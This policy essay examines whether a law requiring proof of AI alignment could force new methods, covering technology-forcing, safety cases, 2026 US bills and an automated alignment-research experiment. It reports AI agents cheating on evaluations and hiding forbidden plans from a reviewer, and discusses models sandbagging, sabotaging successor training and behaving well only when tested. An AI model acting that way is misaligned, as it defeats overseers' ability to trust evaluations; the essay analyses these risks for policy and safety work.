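# Can a Legal Mandate Force Proof of AI Alignment? Technology-Forcing and Unsolved Science

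## Technology-forcing, and what a duty to prove alignment would demand

Technology-forcing means setting a legal requirement that existing technology cannot meet, so that industry must develop new technology to comply. Regulators in the United States used it many times from the 1970s on, mostly against pollution and workplace hazards. In some cases, firms that had no compliant product when the rule appeared were selling one a few years later.

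Suppose a legislature applies the same practice to artificial intelligence and requires the developer of an advanced AI system to show that the system is aligned before proceeding. A system is aligned if it pursues the aims its developers and users intend, even when nobody observes it. For example, a coding assistant asked to repair a faulty program is aligned in this respect if it repairs the program instead of deleting the tests that reveal the fault, and would do the same if nobody read its logs. At the end of 2026, nobody is sure that any developer could show this for its most capable systems. Similar doubt surrounded some of the pollution rules, so we can infer little from it alone about whether the mandate would work. That depends more on exactly what developers would still need to make the showing.

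### What a rule can draw out of an industry

Ashford, Ayers and Stone (1985) argue in *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* that regulators should design rules around the technical response they hope to get. They define invention as the development of a new technical idea, innovation as the first commercially successful application of one, and diffusion as the wide adoption of an innovation by people who did not develop it. The line between innovation and diffusion is blurry, because new users can rarely adopt a technology without modifying it, and heavy modification may amount to a new innovation.

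A new technology usually exists as a prototype before it reaches the market, working at small scale or in a laboratory but not yet in commercial use. Invention covers everything up to the first working version. Innovations can be incremental, adapting known technology, or radical, moving an industry to a different technology.

In this usage, a rule can be more or less technology-forcing. The air-quality standards of the American Clean Air Act are at the strong end, since Congress based them on health rather than on what available equipment could do. The "best available technology" standard of the Clean Water Act is at the mild end, because it mainly spreads existing equipment. Ashford and colleagues call stringency the most important influence on innovation. They consider a rule stringent if it requires a large cut in exposure to a hazard, is costly to meet with existing technology, or requires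 a significant technical change.

They argue that a regulator should decide in advance which technical response to aim for. They offer four options and test their model against ten American regulations on substances including PCBs and asbestos. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

1. Diffusion of existing technology. Something compliant is already in use, and the firms that lack it adopt it. A rule that every AI developer run a safety test which the leading firms already run would call for no more than this.
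2. Simple adaptation. The known technology needs modest changes, as when developers must extend that same test to a dozen more languages.
3. Accelerated development of a radical innovation already in progress. A different technology exists as a prototype or as an active line of research, and the rule supplies a deadline and a reason to spend. An AI example would be a method for reading a model's goals from its internal workings that succeeded on small models and that nobody had yet made work on large ones.
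4. Radical innovation. The industry has to move to a different technology that nobody was bringing to market when the rule arrived.

Four responses were enough for chemicals and dusts. A duty to prove alignment may need a fifth category, the open scientific question, which no known method would answer at any expense. The test for telling it apart from the others is whether, if the developer had unlimited money on the day the law passed, anyone could name a method that would meet the law's requirements. For diffusion and adaptation, the answer is plainly yes. For an innovation in progress, it is probably yes, because the money would pay for the remaining steps.

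A mandate can usually force radical innovation too, though less easily. When American makers of electrical capacitors had to replace PCBs, a class of toxic insulating fluids, they had no finished substitute, but they could measure whether a candidate fluid insulated and whether it burned. More money therefore let them test more candidates. Money can also buy staff and computers to work on an open scientific question, but nobody can write down a programme of work that will end in an answer.

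Ashford and colleagues make the same point in terms of cost, using a diagram that plots the cost of compliance against the remaining risk to health. Reaching a stricter standard with existing technology costs some amount B, and a successful innovation reaches it at a lower cost C, which is why they think a well-designed rule can serve both health and industry. For an open scientific question there is no B, because no amount spent on present methods would reach the standard, and people disagree about whether a C exists. Ashford and colleagues also note that some statutes base standards on what a vigorous research and development effort could achieve. Answering an open question is beyond such an effort, or at least nobody can show that it isn't.

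The test is imprecise because whether a method counts as "known" is a matter of degree. It also describes only the state of knowledge on the day the rule takes effect, and one person's good idea may answer an open question within months. The test does not prove that a rule would fail, since a legal deadline might prompt that idea, and some advocates would be content for development to halt until safety is shown.

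### Being aligned, and being able to show it

People who discuss an alignment mandate often confuse a requirement to make a system aligned with a requirement to demonstrate that it is. The distinction hardly mattered under most pollution rules, because compliance was easy to demonstrate. In 1977, for example, American rules limited the lead in household paint to 0.06% by weight. Reformulating the paint was harder than proving compliance, since a chemist could check any tin.

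Proving that an AI system is aligned may be harder than aligning it. A developer might have an aligned system and no way to prove it, or impressive evidence that a system is aligned when it is not. Regulators see only the evidence, so whatever the statute requires of the system itself, they can enforce only a duty to demonstrate alignment.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a property, as distinct from the property itself. A bridge whose engineering calculations have gone missing can still be sound, but it lacks assurance, and a careful inspector would close it.

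*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety target for a widely available AI model: the chance that it causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million per year. A model could easily meet that target, but showing this with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 30 million years of deployment without such an event. If the yearly chance is p, the probability of seeing no such event in n independent years is (1 − p)ⁿ. An observer can be 95% confident that the chance is below p once that probability falls to 0.05, which takes roughly 3/p years.

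Buhl and colleagues do not propose this, and nobody would. Engineers in other fields avoid the problem by testing components, understanding why they fail, and running trials in conditions that resemble real use. With AI, such trials face a further difficulty called evaluation awareness. A model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, much as a driver slows down for a speed camera. If it does, the trials are no longer a fair sample of how the system behaves in use, and running more of them does not fix that.

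Under a rule of affirmative safety, the developer must show that a system is safe before proceeding, and the regulator need not show that it is dangerous. This legal form is old. Ashford and colleagues list pesticides, food additives, pharmaceuticals and new chemicals among the products whose makers had to demonstrate safety before marketing. A drug company that must prove a new medicine safe knows roughly how to do so, because laboratory studies and clinical trials are established, if imperfect, methods. A duty to prove alignment would impose the same legal requirement without an established method for meeting it.

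A developer might discharge such a duty with a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Nuclear power and aviation use safety cases. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe until given convincing arguments that it is safe. The case must state its objectives, its arguments, its evidence and the scope within which it holds, and it must address outcomes. Buhl and colleagues say that a list of the up-to-date tests a developer ran is not enough, because it describes only a process and somebody must still explain why the results mean that the system is safe.

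Their worked sketch concerns a model open to anyone with a free online account. It rests on what they call an inability argument, which holds that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. Experts set red lines for dangerous capabilities, and evaluators test whether the model crosses them, with a margin for a year of expected improvement. If the argument succeeds, the developer has shown that the model is safe but not that it is aligned, because a weak model with bad aims would also pass.

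For more dangerous systems, Buhl and colleagues mention that a developer could also argue that effective safeguards surround the system, or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophe. Only the last argument comes near to alignment, because it is a claim about what the system would choose to do.

A developer could therefore comply with a statute that requires a model to be "safe" by showing that the model is weak or well contained, but not with one that requires it to be "aligned". Showing that a model is weak is getting harder in any case. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, restricted the release of a model called Mythos. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. It would be hard to argue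 that a model like that is incapable of cyberattacks. Systems with far more dangerous capabilities will need a different kind of safety argument, and Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of such systems".

Even where the methods are mature, some engineers argue that safety cases create a false sense of assurance, since an adequate one is very difficult to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

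### What the law requires at the end of 2026

In late July 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claimed in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* that "no law on the books and no proposal on offer" required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, so it had an interest in claiming this gap existed. By early December, the claim was still true of laws but no longer of proposals.

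Congress has passed no law requiring proof of alignment. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey from late November, reports that the federal government has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards and that proposals for mandatory rules have yet to become law. In 2026 the White House briefly came close to the language of affirmative safety when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which powerful models would reach the public "after they've been proven safe". According to CSIS, the order that followed in June only set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access to their models.

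Practice has been less orderly than the text. ARI notes that in June the administration effectively restricted deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which ARI calls a de facto licensing scheme. In the first week of December the SI Force, a White House body ("SI" stands for superintelligence), gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports the deadline but mentions no penalty for missing it.

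The binding rules are in the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to report critical incidents and publish a safety framework, which is a company's plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut's rules cover only internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Outside audits are optional in California and New York; CSIS notes that earlier drafts of both laws required them, but legislators removed the provision. Tam describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits, so auditors will check whether a firm meets its duties, not whether its model has good aims.

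European law covers more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Its core is similarly a framework, published at least in part, with a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks.

CSIS observes that the heavier state bills failed and that the ones that became law mirror what companies were already doing. In Ashford's terms these are diffusion laws, which spread a practice that the leading firms had adopted voluntarily without forcing any technology. This can be deliberate. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the Californian approach as a way to build the evidence that later regulation will need, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Both positions fit the view that nobody can yet write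 a sensible standard of proof, but they don't help much if dangerous systems arrive before the evidence does.

The proposals have developed considerably since July. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a draft with a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models. By December, the House and Senate had three substantial bills before them, none enacted. The bills are easiest to compare by who would have to prove what.

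| Proposal | Who must prove what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge that a model poses a near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage | Baker Botts |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Commerce Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" before suspending a model | Crowell & Moring |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The model must meet safety standards that the government sets, and government evaluators test it inside the company | Hashim and colleagues |
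| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain approval before release | Hashim and colleagues |
| National AI Charter Act, a framework and not yet a bill | High-risk systems must demonstrate safety in government testing facilities | Broadband Breakfast |

The top two rows leave the burden with the state. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that under Anthropic's draft the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that no other federal agency could suspend a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER power as an emergency order. Such a power also lets a model run until somebody shows that it is dangerous. The last two rows put the burden on the developer. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter proposal, summarised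 in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), comes closest to "show it or do not proceed", but the term it uses is safety. As these sources describe them, none of the five requires a developer to show alignment.

The SAFE AI Act is the bill most likely to create such a duty, because it would leave the content of the standards to a government body. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican and one of its sponsors, says in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before wide release. A developer can do that today by producing its test results, but a standard that required proof of alignment would concern the outcome rather than the process. Hashim and colleagues,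 who consider this the strongest of the bills, report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so the officials writing the standards would have about that long to decide what evidence they could accept.

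## The view that a mandate would produce the missing methods

Some advocates think officials can require proof of alignment before scientists know how to supply it, because the requirement would push developers to find out how. They argue that developers are bad at demonstrating alignment because they have never had to do it. If developers could not release a model without demonstrating that it was aligned, advocates expect they would spend whatever it took to learn.

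Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, comes close to this position. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), he asked a Senate subcommittee for basic safety requirements and for systems that violate them to be removed from the market. He also warned that language models may be forming objectives of their own and that "we have no way to find out what they are", so he evidently did not think the science had to come before the requirements. In January 2026 he told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt that AI companies must prove that their systems are safe and benefit people (*Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden*, 2026). He added that "safe" is hard to define exactly for AI, though fairly simple to define for an aircraft.

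He and eight co-authors make the forcing claim itself in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). A red line is a behaviour that an AI system must never show, such as copying itself or breaking into a computer. They argue that a red line will advance safety engineering only if complying with it is hard and takes much more than adding a filter to the model's output. This difficulty is close to what Ashford and colleagues call stringency.

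The Future of Life Institute (2025), led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, proposed legally binding standards for AI like those in other high-impact industries, "incentivizing companies to innovate to meet them". Tegmark told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies should have to show independent, government-appointed experts that the benefits outweigh the harms (openparliament.ca). He would start with child safety, where he sees support from both American parties, and add other standards once that precedent exists.

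### Much of the work is adoption

Developers already have parts of a demonstration. They test models for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders probe them and run automated audits. Some also try to read a model's aims from its internal workings, a field called interpretability. Developers do this work unevenly, and until recently it was voluntary. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in 2025, and four had done so. California now requires every large developer to publish one, which didn't require anyone to invent new methods.

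Buhl and colleagues also think developers will have to write safety cases to learn how to write good ones, and that spelling out an argument exposes gaps that can be missed in test results. Safety cases spread in other industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that firms could follow fixed design rules without assessing their systems as a whole. A law that required a safety case for each frontier model would force developers to start writing them, though many of the early ones would probably be poor.

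The mature parts, however, support only the inability argument, which is not evidence of good aims. Buhl and colleagues list interpretability and mathematical proof among the possible sources of evidence that a capable model can be trusted. They call these fields nascent and say that robust techniques, if they come at all, will probably need much more investment. This helps the advocates a little, since it implies that a lack of money is part of the reason the methods are missing.

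Russell would not build on the existing tests. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he says that researchers should make systems "safe by construction", so that the systems need no testing if the researchers do their job right. He wants AI to become more like aviation and nuclear power. In Ashford's terms, making AI safe by construction is a radical innovation, and a mandate designed around today's tests would not bring it about.

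### Why firms hold back

The buyer of a coding assistant can tell within a day whether the code works, but she cannot tell how good the evidence for the assistant's alignment is, so she won't pay extra for better evidence. A developer that spends a year gathering that evidence may just end up releasing a year after its rivals. According to the under-investment argument, firms will therefore neglect assurance even if the people running them are worried.

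Russell told NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, that nearly all the leading AI chief executives admit an enormous risk to humanity and say in private, "I wish I could stop". He said only Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said this publicly, so the evidence for the others is Russell's account of private conversations. If his account is accurate, these executives want a constraint that none of them can adopt alone.

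Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a game-theoretic model in which a rule supplies such a constraint. A company G creates a general-purpose system and raises its safety from zero to β₀. A second company, D, adapts the system for a particular use and raises its safety further, to β₁. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety, rβ₁, of which G takes a share δ. Costs grow with the square of each company's effort, so the payoffs are:

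U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Each company bears the full cost of its own effort but collects only part of the return, so both stop too early. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company. Suppose that r is 4, both cost constants are 1 and the companies split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety when G finishes (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | G's payoff | D's payoff |
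|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum of 1.6 for D only | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Minimum of 1.2 for G and 2.4 for D | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

If the rule binds only D, G knows that D must reach 1.6, so G spends nothing on safety and the product is less safe than with no rule. If the rule binds both at a higher level, each can count on the other's effort, the product is safer and both companies earn more. This suggests that an AI mandate should bind the developers of the underlying models, and that binding only the businesses that build on them could do harm.

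Laufer and colleagues' model gives advocates a respectable reason to think that firms under-invest in safety and might even welcome a rule. It is much less useful for judging whether a rule would produce methods that nobody has, because it assumes that a company can buy any level of safety at a known price and that the regulator can tell what level it bought. Both assumptions are in dispute for alignment. In this version of the model, revenue also rises with safety, whereas advocates complain that customers do not pay for assurance. If revenue did not rise with safety, companies would have no reason to welcome the rule, although the public still might.

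### Developers know more, but do they know enough?

Developers seem best placed to find the missing methods. Buhl and colleagues compare two kinds of regulation. In one, officials specify which tests and safeguards a firm must use. In the other, the firm chooses its own methods and defends the result in a safety case. Officials have less information, money and expertise than developers, so their rules may lock in poor practice, and firms have little incentive to do more than the rules require. Developers learn about a new system first, and some of what they know is hard to pass on even under a duty to share it. Only a few frontier developers exist, and they can afford the cost.

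The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's main AI testing body. Its budget is $15 million, according to Sexton (2026) in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Sexton would give it at least $100 million a year. He wants mandatory vetting of frontier models, by CAISI or by licensed private auditors, and would bar developers from releasing a model that fails. He points out that the FRONTIER Act requires auditors who find an imminent catastrophic risk to report it within 72 hours, but does not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should go out.

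Sexton acknowledges that both routes have weaknesses. Developers would pay the private auditors, who could become rubber stamps. A government agency would be slower, and it would give the White House a way to pressure particular companies. He cites the June restrictions on Anthropic, which came after another company found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

His proposal depends mostly on the adoption of existing methods. The auditors would ask whether a model is safe to release, and above all whether somebody could use it to cause a catastrophe. He calls a favourable answer "an assessment, not a scientific fact". With enough staff, CAISI could probably start these audits using existing tests. But developers would not have to show that a model is aligned, so the regime would put little pressure on them to develop the missing methods.

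Buhl and colleagues say that developers know more than regulators, but that even developers lack a mechanistic understanding of their models, which later safety cases may have to rest on. Developers' greater knowledge is a good reason for a legislature to ask them for proof of alignment, but it does not show that they can provide it. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that regulators may want to wait to use safety cases until they can tell developers more clearly what they expect.

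### Industries that said it could not be done

Advocates can also point to history. American carmakers protested in the early 1970s that they could not meet new exhaust limits, but by the 1975 model year they were fitting catalytic converters to most new cars. Medicine is a more relevant precedent because regulation there seems to have produced knowledge as well as products. In a study of the lessons of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI, the AI Now Institute (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency existed to motivate companies to research them. In a Wall Street Journal interview reported by MIT News, Tegmark recommended something like an FDA for AI.

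Drug companies have an advantage, however, because their researchers can count how many patients recover without knowing why a drug works. They therefore know what result to aim for long before they have a theory. AI developers have comparable measures for a few specific kinds of misbehaviour, and there is good evidence that effort leads to progress on those.

### What effort buys once a failure can be measured

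The best evidence comes from an experiment of August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of alignment researchers. Chen did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and the agents ran on the company's Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on ten failures that researchers already know how to measure:

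- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with harmful requests that a user has disguised
- obedience to instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- claims that the model's source does not support
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any result, and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions. Chen and colleagues barred the agents from copying the behaviour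 of a stronger model and rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general ability.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

(score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.9, where 1 is perfect, has closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks by multiplying the shares and taking the root (the geometric mean). A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, so agents could not win by improving on one test and ignoring the rest.

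Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always in audits with Petri, a tool that simulates multi-turn adversarial conversations. Training against a single benchmark did not generalise this way, so it mattered that the agents had several measures of each failure.

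Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved general ability and scored above zero. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

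The comparison favors the agents, as Anthropic acknowledges, because they could try again after failing, while the humans submitted an idea once and could not revise it. Anthropic therefore reads the result as evidence for a workflow in which Claude finds promising methods and humans refine them, rather than as a direct comparison. Chen and colleagues add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards, and that researchers at frontier companies, with more time and resources, might have done better. On deception, Anthropic's summary reports that agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. But the 20% is the average of six people's proposals, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

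A smaller trial came closer to what a developer under a mandate would face. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap, as measured by Petri audits covering all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

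Earlier work also supports this view. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reports an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. If a statute named a failure and a way to measure it, developers could probably make progress quickly and cheaply. This is the best support the advocates have. It also slightly weakens the under-investment argument, because the company that did the research was not legally required to do it.

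### Failures that nobody has listed

Chen's paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and describes the failures as "well-characterized". The agents' method depends entirely on having a score to improve. Chen and colleagues say that some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to justify one, and that the agents then have no score to work on.

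A developer can fix a failure with one method that makes one behaviour rarer, but showing that a system is aligned requires grounds for confidence about every behaviour that matters, including those nobody has thought of. A model that works honestly for months and sabotages its work only when asked to help train its successor could score perfectly on all ten sets of benchmarks. Chen and colleagues measured only the ten failures and say that the result of the Opus trial does not directly apply to overall alignment. They also warn that mitigating one failure can worsen another. A developer would notice this only if somebody were measuring the other failure.

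Even for the listed failures, the agents produced improvement rather than proof, and their best result closed only 96% of the gap. Russell's red lines avoid part of this problem because they name the forbidden behaviour in advance, and he and his co-authors want that behaviour to be well-defined and measurable. But they also want high-confidence guarantees that a system will never cross the line, so a developer would still have to show that the behaviour never happens. They call formal proof the gold standard for software, though they allow that other approaches are possible.

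A mandate could also make developers produce persuasive but unsound evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a programme of automated alignment research might fail. The agents might sabotage it. They might find no solution, in which case people would at least know that the problem is unsolved. Or the results might look compelling but contain errors that neither people nor agents spot, leaving the developer wrongly confident. Bowkis and colleagues think the third failure is a danger even if the other two never arise, because much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. A legal deadline would probably increase this danger, since the developer needs a case that satisfies the reviewer by a certain date.

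In Chen's experiment, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, as cheating. Most of the cheats re-ran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases the agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of those eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could manipulate the evaluation.

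Advocates can reply that a mandate would fund the search for failures as well as the fixes. Chen and colleagues suggest ways to start: train a model to forecast the next generation's failures from those of earlier ones, estimate how often very rare failures would happen without waiting for them to occur, and turn each newly discovered failure into a realistic test. These are concrete projects that money could speed up. Each would reduce the number of unknown failures, though no one could tell when none remained. A regulator would have to decide how much remaining doubt to accept, as aviation regulators do.

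Slow experiments are a further difficulty. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train and a benchmark scored it immediately. Harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many long runs to detect them reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. More money would pay for more runs, but each would still take days.

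## The view that showing alignment is an open scientific question

Critics of the forcing argument think developers face a more basic problem than slow experiments, which would only delay a developer who knew what to look for. They argue that nobody can name a method that would show a highly capable system to be aligned, however much the developer spent. On this view, how to prove alignment is an open scientific question, and a law requiring proof would demand knowledge that nobody has.

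Some people who want affirmative safety concede that showing alignment is an open scientific question. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposes that governments ban AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer presents affirmative evidence of safety. Miotti, of the campaign group Control AI, wrote these proposals for Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. Under his proposal, a company might have to show that it understands how its system reaches conclusions, that it knows every fact the system knows, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking the system's safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. A developer could estimate that cost by paying people to attack the system, but it is much less clear how it could establish the rest. Miotti says his list is only illustrative because "AI experts do not know how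 to show affirmative safety". He finds this concerning and thinks companies may have to explore new approaches.

Models have improved greatly since 2023, but expert opinion on this point has hardly changed. More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. The report calls alignment "an open scientific problem" and describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards.

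Their evidence stops in December 2025. The following May, more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries, including some who worked for AI developers, met in Singapore. The resulting *Singapore Consensus 2026*, from Singapore's AI Safety Institute (2026), concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour, and that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst case. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that exists. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how sycophantic GPT-4o had become, although researchers already knew about sycophancy and had ways to measure it. The model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

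Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who both want legally binding standards, sat on the steering committee for the Singapore document. So the advocates and the critics seem to largely agree about the state of the science but disagree about how a law would affect it.

Nobody has shown that a proof of alignment is impossible, and Singapore AISI lists research that might one day lead to one. Some economists doubt that demand can produce missing science, but the critics' claim concerns only the methods known today.

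A proof would also need a precise definition of alignment. Singapore AISI distinguishes verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification and the system meet people's needs. Russell's remark that safety is easier to define for an aircraft than for AI applies here, because nobody has specified what developers and users intend across every task they might give a general-purpose system. A developer would have to write that specification first, and a system could still meet it while doing something harmful that the developer forgot to exclude.

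### What a test-based argument assumes

The inability argument, that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, is the best-developed safety argument that developers have, but it still rests on assumptions that nobody can fully check. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list these assumptions in *Declare and Justify* and argue that regulators should make developers state and justify each one.

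Evaluators usually list the ways a model could cause harm, design smaller tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, try hard to get the model to do them, and restrict the model if it succeeds. To test whether a model could break into a power company's network, for example, they might give it a hacking exercise on a practice network. If it fails, they might infer that it could not carry out the real attack. This inference depends on three assumptions.

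Developers also want to know whether their next model will be dangerous, since some models may be unsafe even to create. To predict this, they look for precursors, abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. This method requires seven more assumptions. The table lists all ten, with Barnett and Thiergart's view of whether a developer could justify each.

| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the model acts on its own |
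|---|---|---|
| *Existing models* | | |
| Evaluators have considered every route to harm | Perhaps | Much harder |
| A model that fails the stand-in task would fail the real one | Perhaps | Unclear how |
| Evaluators drew out the model's full ability | Perhaps | Unclear how |
| *Future models* | | |
| Evaluators have considered every route open to the next models | Perhaps, but not yet | Not feasible |
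| The stand-in tasks measure the precursors | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| Dangerous abilities cannot appear without the precursors | Not at present | Not at present |
| Evaluators drew out the precursors fully | As for existing models | As for existing models |
| The gap between precursor and danger is long enough to stop in | No | No |
| Developers track everything that raises ability | Perhaps | Perhaps |
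| Forecasts from the tests are accurate | No track record yet | No track record yet |

The assumptions about misuse are mostly empirical, because evaluators can compare themselves with attackers. Evaluators can retrain the model and use a version that has had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If evaluators with these advantages cannot get a model to help with a dangerous task, attackers probably cannot either. This no longer holds if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because attackers then have the same advantages. Singapore AISI considers it unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst case for such models.

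When a model acts on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to compare themselves with, so they would have to find the model's true limit, and the model might underperform on purpose. It might also find a route to harm that no person has thought of, or one that does not require the skill the stand-in task measures. More staff would find more routes, but nobody knows how to check that the list is complete.

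An auditor could check some of the assumptions about future models by inspecting a developer's records of computing power, data and training methods. Evaluators could also, in principle, test their forecasting by publishing predictions and scoring them, although Barnett and Thiergart point out that there may be few generations of models to practise on before one is dangerous.

Developers rely most visibly on the assumption that there will be a gap between the appearance of precursor capabilities and dangerous ones. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Google reported that the model had passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks and that revisions over the next few months might reach the critical level. The warning came first in that case, but one case is little evidence of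 how long the next gap will be, and no method exists for predicting it.

Barnett and Thiergart's conclusions are the judgements of two researchers in 2024, not experimental results, and someone may since have found a way to justify an assumption they thought hopeless. All ten assumptions also concern what a model can do. A developer who relied on a model having good aims would have to assume, at least, that the model behaves in use as it does in tests.

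### Three million tests

Testing can establish a great deal when that further assumption holds. Suppose the developer of the coding assistant wants to show that it deletes the tests in fewer than one job in a million. If the assistant does n independent jobs without deleting any tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, by the same reasoning as in the calculation about catastrophe-free years. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about three million jobs without a deletion.

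Running three million test jobs would be expensive, but it is an engineering problem. If each job took an hour, at the $4 an hour that Chen's research agents cost to run, the total would be $12 million, for a kind of system that can cost billions to develop. A program could check each result automatically. A single deletion would not necessarily invalidate the test, because with one failure in n jobs the upper bound on the failure rate becomes about 4.7/n. A developer that planned 4.7 million jobs could therefore find one deletion and still claim a rate below one in a million.

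The jobs must be independent, since three million slight variations on one job provide little more evidence than the original. They must also be representative of what customers will ask for. A developer can approximate this by sampling from the jobs that customers already set. That is usually good enough for finding careless faults, because a careless assistant makes mistakes whether or not anyone is watching.

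A bound of this kind can still be too weak. If customers set 100 million jobs a day, one failure in a million allows 100 failures a day, which might be tolerable if the failures are deleted tests but not if they are sabotage. A developer could get a tighter bound by testing more jobs. But if the assistant can tell test jobs from real ones and behaves well only on test jobs, three million successes limit its failure rate only in tests.

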